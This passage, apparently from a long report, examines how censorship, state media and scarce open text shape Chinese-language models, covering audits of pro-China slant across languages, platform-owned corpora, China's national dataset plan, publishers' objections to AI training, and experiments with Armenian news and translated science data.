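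For an earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts, who both later worked on the Nature study, trained simple language software on Baidu's encyclopedia, which is censored, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which is not. The software represented each word by numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words such as "democracy" had more negative associations in the software trained on Baidu's encyclopedia. The two encyclopedias also have different contributors and cover different subjects, so censorship may not account for the whole difference.

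Censorship is also one possible explanation for why Llama 2 became more favourable to China after training on Chinese web text without the scripts. When censors remove critical pages, the remaining pages are more favourable on average, even though no official wrote them, and deduplication would not detect the change. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 pages about a policy are critical, 40 are favourable and 20 are neutral. If censors remove 30 of the critical pages, the favourable share rises from 40% to 57%.

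State media also have an advantage on the open web. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets rarely charge for access, because they do not depend on readers' money as independent newspapers do. This adds to the effect of closed platforms.

### Newer models and the role of Chinese rules

By the time the study appeared in 2026, after almost a year and a half in review, developers had largely retired the models it originally tested. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests and published the results on a project website. One page, *Model Audit*, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reports that all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

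Solomon Messing, a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language, across the 37 countries and China. He adds that newer models complete state media phrases far more often than the old ones did. *Memorization Evidence* links this to the newer models' size, since larger models generally memorise more, so the higher rate does not show that developers now use more state media.

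The repetition differs from the original in ways that affect exact comparisons. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and the team left out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that in the 37-country test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models were not all compared on the same questions. The team did not repeat the experiment with further training on these newer commercial models, because it requires access to the weights.

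Models from outside China help researchers separate the effects of China's chatbot rules from those of text on the web. The rules for public chatbots apply to DeepSeek's developer, so a favourable answer from DeepSeek could come from the rules, the text, or both. They do not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company offers its chatbots in mainland China. If these companies' models are also more favourable in Chinese, the rules on output cannot be the direct cause, and the text becomes a more likely one.

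The gap between languages is a poor measure for DeepSeek itself. V4 Pro's answer about China was the more favourable one in Chinese in 59% of comparisons, a smaller gap than one might expect. The reason is that its English answers were already strongly favourable. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength in each language and assumes that:

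probability that A's answer is judged more favourable than B's = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the strength of the average model, so its answer would be the more favourable one in about 98% (40 ÷ 41) of comparisons with an average model. It ranked first in both languages. In the original study, an older DeepSeek model gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

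These results are consistent with two influences, developer tuning and training text. Tuning a model to follow political rules would probably produce a strong slant in both languages, while training text would probably produce a much stronger slant in Chinese, because a question in Chinese leads a model to continue as Chinese sources would. The two influences are hard to separate cleanly, though, because American developers also tune their models in Chinese, perhaps with slanted examples or human ratings, and DeepSeek's training text may differ from theirs.

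A developer could also hide the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English before answering it. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only the visible symptom of the text's influence. They found no evidence that governments wrote the scripts with language models in mind. The scripts were meant for newspaper readers and reached the models because they were free, abundant and widely copied.

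## How model builders replace the missing text

A company that wants a good Chinese or Korean model can use more than the text crawlers collect. It may own a platform full of text. It can also license books, use government datasets, translate English material or have another model write new text. Each of these fills only some of the gaps.

### What platform owners disclose

The South Korean search company Naver has given the clearest account. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes its Korean model HyperCLOVA and lists the training text by source:

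| Source | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Cafes (discussion groups) | 83.3 | 15% |
| News | 73.8 | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| KiN (questions and answers) | 27.3 | 5% |
| Everything else | 62.7 | 11% |

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) confirms that the blogs, cafes, news and KiN posts came from Naver's own services. Blogs, cafes and KiN alone supplied 68% of the corpus. By comparison, less than 0.02% of the characters in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 were Korean. The list does not separate public cafe posts from members-only ones. Naver's later *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on the next generation of the model, is less specific and mentions only "various sources".

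Tencent, which owns WeChat, discloses much less. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company cleaned its pretraining data, including 250 billion tokens on science, technology and mathematics, but not where the data came from. The cleaning removes documents that duplicate each other in meaning, which could catch the rewritten reposts that MinHash misses. It could also delete independent accounts that happen to agree, such as those of the 30 writers who each looked up Heron Bridge in the archive.

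Bilibili falls between the two. Li and colleagues credit their model's lively conversation to a large "curated community-forum corpus". They do not name the forums, so the text could come from Bilibili, other sites or both.

ByteDance and Xiaohongshu also develop language models and hold enormous numbers of posts. They may well train on those posts, but owning them does not prove it. Test scores are also inconclusive. ByteDance's Doubao scored slightly lower on Chinese SimpleQA than OpenAI's o1-preview, although OpenAI has no access to Douyin's data. The questions may have been about facts that the open web covers well.

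A platform owner that trained on posts from its own site could also keep information that reposts lose, such as the account name, the date and, on WeChat, the mark for original articles. Neither Tencent nor Bilibili mentions doing this when describing its data. Such a collection does not help other developers. Zheng and Yang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, write that leading platforms are building "data moats" and that developers can no longer rely on cheap mass crawling. They argue for public corpora instead.

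### The national dataset plan

China's National Data Administration issued a plan for such datasets on 3 June 2026. By the end of 2028, the agency aims to have a range of datasets that industries have tested in real applications, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). The target includes no quantity. In *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026), Hoffman counts 19 sectors in the plan, from farming to public security, and five newer fields, such as self-driving cars.

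The plan may do little to replace the writing inside apps. Hoffman describes an official standard that sorts datasets into three types. General knowledge comes from encyclopaedias and internet platforms, industry knowledge from academic papers and official documents, and specialised knowledge from organisations' internal systems. The National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan* (2026), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, covers industry and specialised knowledge, but an essay on WeChat would count as general knowledge.

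It is hard to tell from China's official totals how much text its datasets contain. People's Daily Online's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that the datasets held more than 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up from about 400 a year earlier by Hoffman's account. At about four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3, a leading model, take up roughly 0.14 petabytes. The official total is about 10,000 times as large, so most of it must be something other than prose, probably images, video and measurements. Jiang's *The world faces an AI data crunch* (2026) reports that the plan extends to images, audio and video, partly for training robots.

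The official definition of quality is also partly political. Hoffman reports that a dataset should have a "correct" viewpoint and contain nothing that violates socialist core values. A developer that replaced crawled pages with these datasets would get less spam, but possibly an even narrower range of opinion on Chinese politics. The draft is more promising on provenance because it calls for data to be traceable throughout its lifecycle. That could preserve a record of where a dataset came from, though not necessarily of who wrote each text in it.

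Local governments have been slow to build and share public corpora. *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放* (Wang, He and Zheng, 2026), a study of local government practice, traces this to a chain of problems. Officials are unsure what a corpus is, so they see little reason to build one and don't develop the necessary skills. They also worry about security and legal liability if they publish anything.

### Copyright and publishers' bans

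Books could supply much of the careful writing that the open web lacks, but Chinese law gives developers little certainty. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a law firm's guide to AI disputes, think courts are likely to find that unlicensed training infringes the right to copy a work. The National Data Administration's draft plan for sectoral AI datasets proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use", which would have helped developers. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) describes the final version as more modest and suggests that the authorities are struggling with the intellectual-property questions.

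Some publishers have begun to object openly. In March 2026, Huaxia Publishing House published a new edition of two Daoist classics with a notice forbidding anyone to use the book for AI training. Readers noticed it in August. The publisher told 紫牛新闻 (*“禁止将本书用于人工智能训练”引热议，一纸声明能带来什么*, 2026) that it would find such a ban very hard to enforce and meant the notice mainly as a statement of principle. A printed book is harder to protect than a website, which can at least try to block crawlers, because anyone can buy the book and scan it.

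The notice could still matter in court. According to the same article, an explicit objection can weaken a fair use claim and makes it hard for a company to claim ignorance or implied permission. Penguin Random House began printing similar notices in 2024. Other publishers prefer to negotiate, and a manager at Oxford University Press said that year academic publishers should explore working with AI companies.

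### A bottleneck or an advantage?

Many Chinese experts regard data as a bottleneck. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, judge China's corpora too small and too low in quality for the models that companies want to train, and propose a national platform to manage them. The Next Web reports that Chinese developers pay more for each useful token than Western developers do. It also quotes Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who wants the authorities to digitise archives, old manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects as a partial remedy. A county archive that holds the 1931 report on Heron Bridge would be one such source.

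Others expect data to become an advantage for China. On 5 July 2026, the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily devoted a full page to Chinese-language resources for AI and called for faster, better coordinated work. Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* that analysts consider language data "more winnable" than chips, which the United States can restrict, though they acknowledge problems with scarcity and quality.

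The two views are compatible because one describes the current supply of text and the other describes what policy might achieve. China has a lot of text that foreign developers lack, but text inside WeChat is at most an advantage for Tencent. For the country as a whole to have an advantage, platforms, publishers and local governments would have to share much more than they do now. The plan for industry datasets is stronger evidence of progress in manufacturing or medical data than in general Chinese prose.

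### News and translated science in Armenian

In Armenian, a smaller language, model builders have plenty of news text but little else. Arakelyan and colleagues continued the pretraining of Google's Gemma-4-E4B for 10 billion tokens, mostly on the Armenian news corpus from which they had removed duplicates. In the first version, the text was 75% news, 20% English web pages and 5% computer code. In the second, they cut news to 69% and added 6% mathematics and science problems, two-thirds of them translated into Armenian and the rest in English.

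They tried each mixture with a high and a low learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original model and three of the four runs.

| Test | Original model | News, high rate | News, low rate | News and science, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 61.9 | 40.7 | 55.0 | 71.6 |
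| School and professional subjects | 34.3 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 33.7 |
| Questions with an Armenian context | 41.6 | 33.5 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Average of six tests | 47.7 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 50.0 |

News alone made the model slightly better at grammar but much worse at reading, where it lost 21.2 points at the high rate. The low rate recovered two-thirds of that loss. With the science problems added, the average was 2.2 points above the original model's (before rounding). Every run included the English pages, so they did not prevent the damage by themselves.

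Another Armenian model, HyGPT-10b, shows a similar pattern. It scored 2.5 points higher in grammar than the Google model its developers started from, but 17.1 points lower in reading. The developers have not published its training text, so outsiders cannot confirm the cause.

A corpus dominated by news can therefore produce a model that writes well but has weaker comprehension. This result applies only loosely to Chinese. News made up 28% of the documents in ChineseWebText 2.0, far less than in the Armenian corpus, and losing existing abilities, as the Armenian model did, differs from never acquiring them. Each result also comes from a single training run.

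It is also unclear why the science problems helped so much. They cover different subjects from news, they consist of questions with worked answers, and the team had checked them carefully. Arakelyan and colleagues say they cannot yet separate these causes. The question format probably explains much of the gain on tests where the model had to write out its answer. On one of these, accuracy rose from 4% to 92%, and a model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from algebra and science problems.

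The same project trained small models from scratch to compare sources. The researchers measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Models trained on the news corpus were best at predicting new articles, while those trained on web crawls did better on web pages and Wikipedia. Combining the news corpus with CulturaX gave the best average, 0.532, compared with 0.545 for the best single source. The news corpus was therefore useful when added to Armenian web text, but it was a poor substitute for that text.

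Two substitutes for the missing text had opposite effects. Repeating the news corpus kept helping, though less each time. The average score for a model with 410 million parameters, where lower is better, fell from 0.649 after one pass to 0.559 after four and 0.526 after eight. Replacing part of the Armenian news with Russian news steadily worsened predictions of Armenian, from 0.561 with no Russian to 0.577 when half the text was Russian. The total amount of training was fixed in that comparison, so a builder who could add Russian text without removing Armenian might see a different result.

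### What translation leaves out

The Armenian science problems were translated unusually well because mathematics allows a strict check. Before translation, the software replaced all numbers and formulas with placeholders so that the translating model could not alter them. A different model then tried to solve each Armenian problem without seeing the answer. If it succeeded, the translation had probably kept everything that mattered. If it failed, it tried the English original. If it failed on that too, the difficulty was probably not in the translation, so the team kept the problem and labeled it.

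About 97% of the 386,071 problems passed, some after a second attempt. Two native speakers then read a sample of 300 and accepted 299. This method would not work for an essay or a joke, which have no answer to check.

Even a perfect translation adds no facts to the original. If no English page mentions Heron Bridge, translating the whole English web into Chinese would not supply its opening date. A model that writes synthetic text is also limited to what it has learned, unless someone gives it a source. If it has learned the wrong opening date, 1928, from reposts, its new articles may repeat that date in many wordings. Models learn a fact more effectively from varied wordings than from identical copies, so synthetic text could strengthen the error.

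Translated text can also directly harm a model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a model for Tamil, a language of southern India and Sri Lanka, reports that translated instruction data made an earlier version worse. For the new model, the developers had 8.8 billion tokens of translated Tamil but limited it to about 1.5 billion of the 50 billion tokens used in training.

Everyday language is especially hard to replace. Many Tamil speakers type in Latin letters and mix in English. The Tamil model was trained on about 1.35 billion tokens in Latin letters, but people had written only about 20 million of them. Machine translation and other models generated the rest, so the model learned casual Tamil almost entirely from machine-generated text.

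Cantonese has a similar problem, because its speakers usually write formal texts in standard Chinese. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), researchers searched every Common Crawl release from 2013 to 2025 and found 477,298 Cantonese documents, of which only 31,505 passed their quality test. These supplied 5.4% of the training tokens. Web fiction supplied 17.1% and was the only source with long stretches of continuous Cantonese. Novels record speech better than translations do, but they still capture only a narrow range of it.

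*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) described synthetic training data in Chinese as little explored at the beginning of 2025, and attributed this to the cost of generating the text and the difficulty of making sure it was useful.

### Strong models from a thin web

Chinese companies have nevertheless built some of the world's best open models. Their technical reports only partly explain how, because most disclose little about the languages in their corpora. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) discloses a fair amount about a Chinese model, while *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the total size of its corpus without the share of each language. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a newer Korean model. The table compares these models with Naver's and Bilibili's.

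| Model | Disclosed training text |
|---|---|
| Tele-FLM | 2 trillion tokens, about two English for each Chinese |
| HyperCLOVA X | A third Korean, a third code, a third other languages (largely English) |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects |
| Index-1.9B (Bilibili) | 2.8 trillion tokens, four Chinese for every five English, and 6% code |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% from Nvidia's open Nemotron datasets |

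Even these models, from companies that know Chinese or Korean well, are trained on a lot of English text. Tele-FLM's developers say they preferred English because the Chinese pages in Common Crawl were less informative and lower in quality.

Newer reports may disclose even less. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5 have not announced how much text they used. The researchers had to use six invented mixtures of languages and code to estimate how often those models had seen particular tokens.

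*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on Tencent's translation model, reports 1.3 trillion tokens in 112 languages other than Chinese and English, but its description of the corpus gives no total for those two.

The open Chinese web is small mainly in comparison with the English one. CulturaX has 227 billion Chinese tokens out of 6.3 trillion, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, and another open corpus, MAP-CC, has about 800 billion. Bilibili's model could have been trained on up to 1.2 trillion Chinese tokens, if other languages made up a negligible part of its corpus, which is enough for a model to learn to write excellent Chinese.

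Builders can also find text outside web pages. Alibaba used software to extract text from many PDF-like documents and, after further processing, obtained trillions of additional tokens for Qwen3. The company does not say how many of these tokens were Chinese.

English text, code and mathematics can supply much of a model's ability to reason, since a proof or a program works the same way in any language. This ability raises test scores, but the form of the training text also affects them. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Bilibili's model that differed only in the last stage of training, where one received 7% instruction data, such as questions with answers. That version scored 52.4% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, while the other scored 43.6%. A high score on a Chinese exam is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a wide range of Chinese text.

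A model that gets better at reasoning does not reliably learn more local facts. In the Armenian experiment, the model trained on news and science scored 4.0 points above the original model on questions with an Armenian context, but training on news alone at the same low rate added 2.0 points, and each score had a margin of error of 4.1. The result on the national history exam depended on which science problems the model was trained on. It scored 2.5 points with a sample of them and 0.75 with the full collection, compared with 1.0 for the original model. The exam was small and the two sets had different proportions of mathematics, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

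The comparison of global and local questions described earlier gives clearer evidence for Chinese. GPT-4o was the best model overall but scored less than half as high as DeepSeek-R1 on local Chinese questions, so general ability evidently did not make up for missing local knowledge. Those questions came from Wikipedia, which any developer can download, so both models would probably do worse on facts that appear only inside an app.
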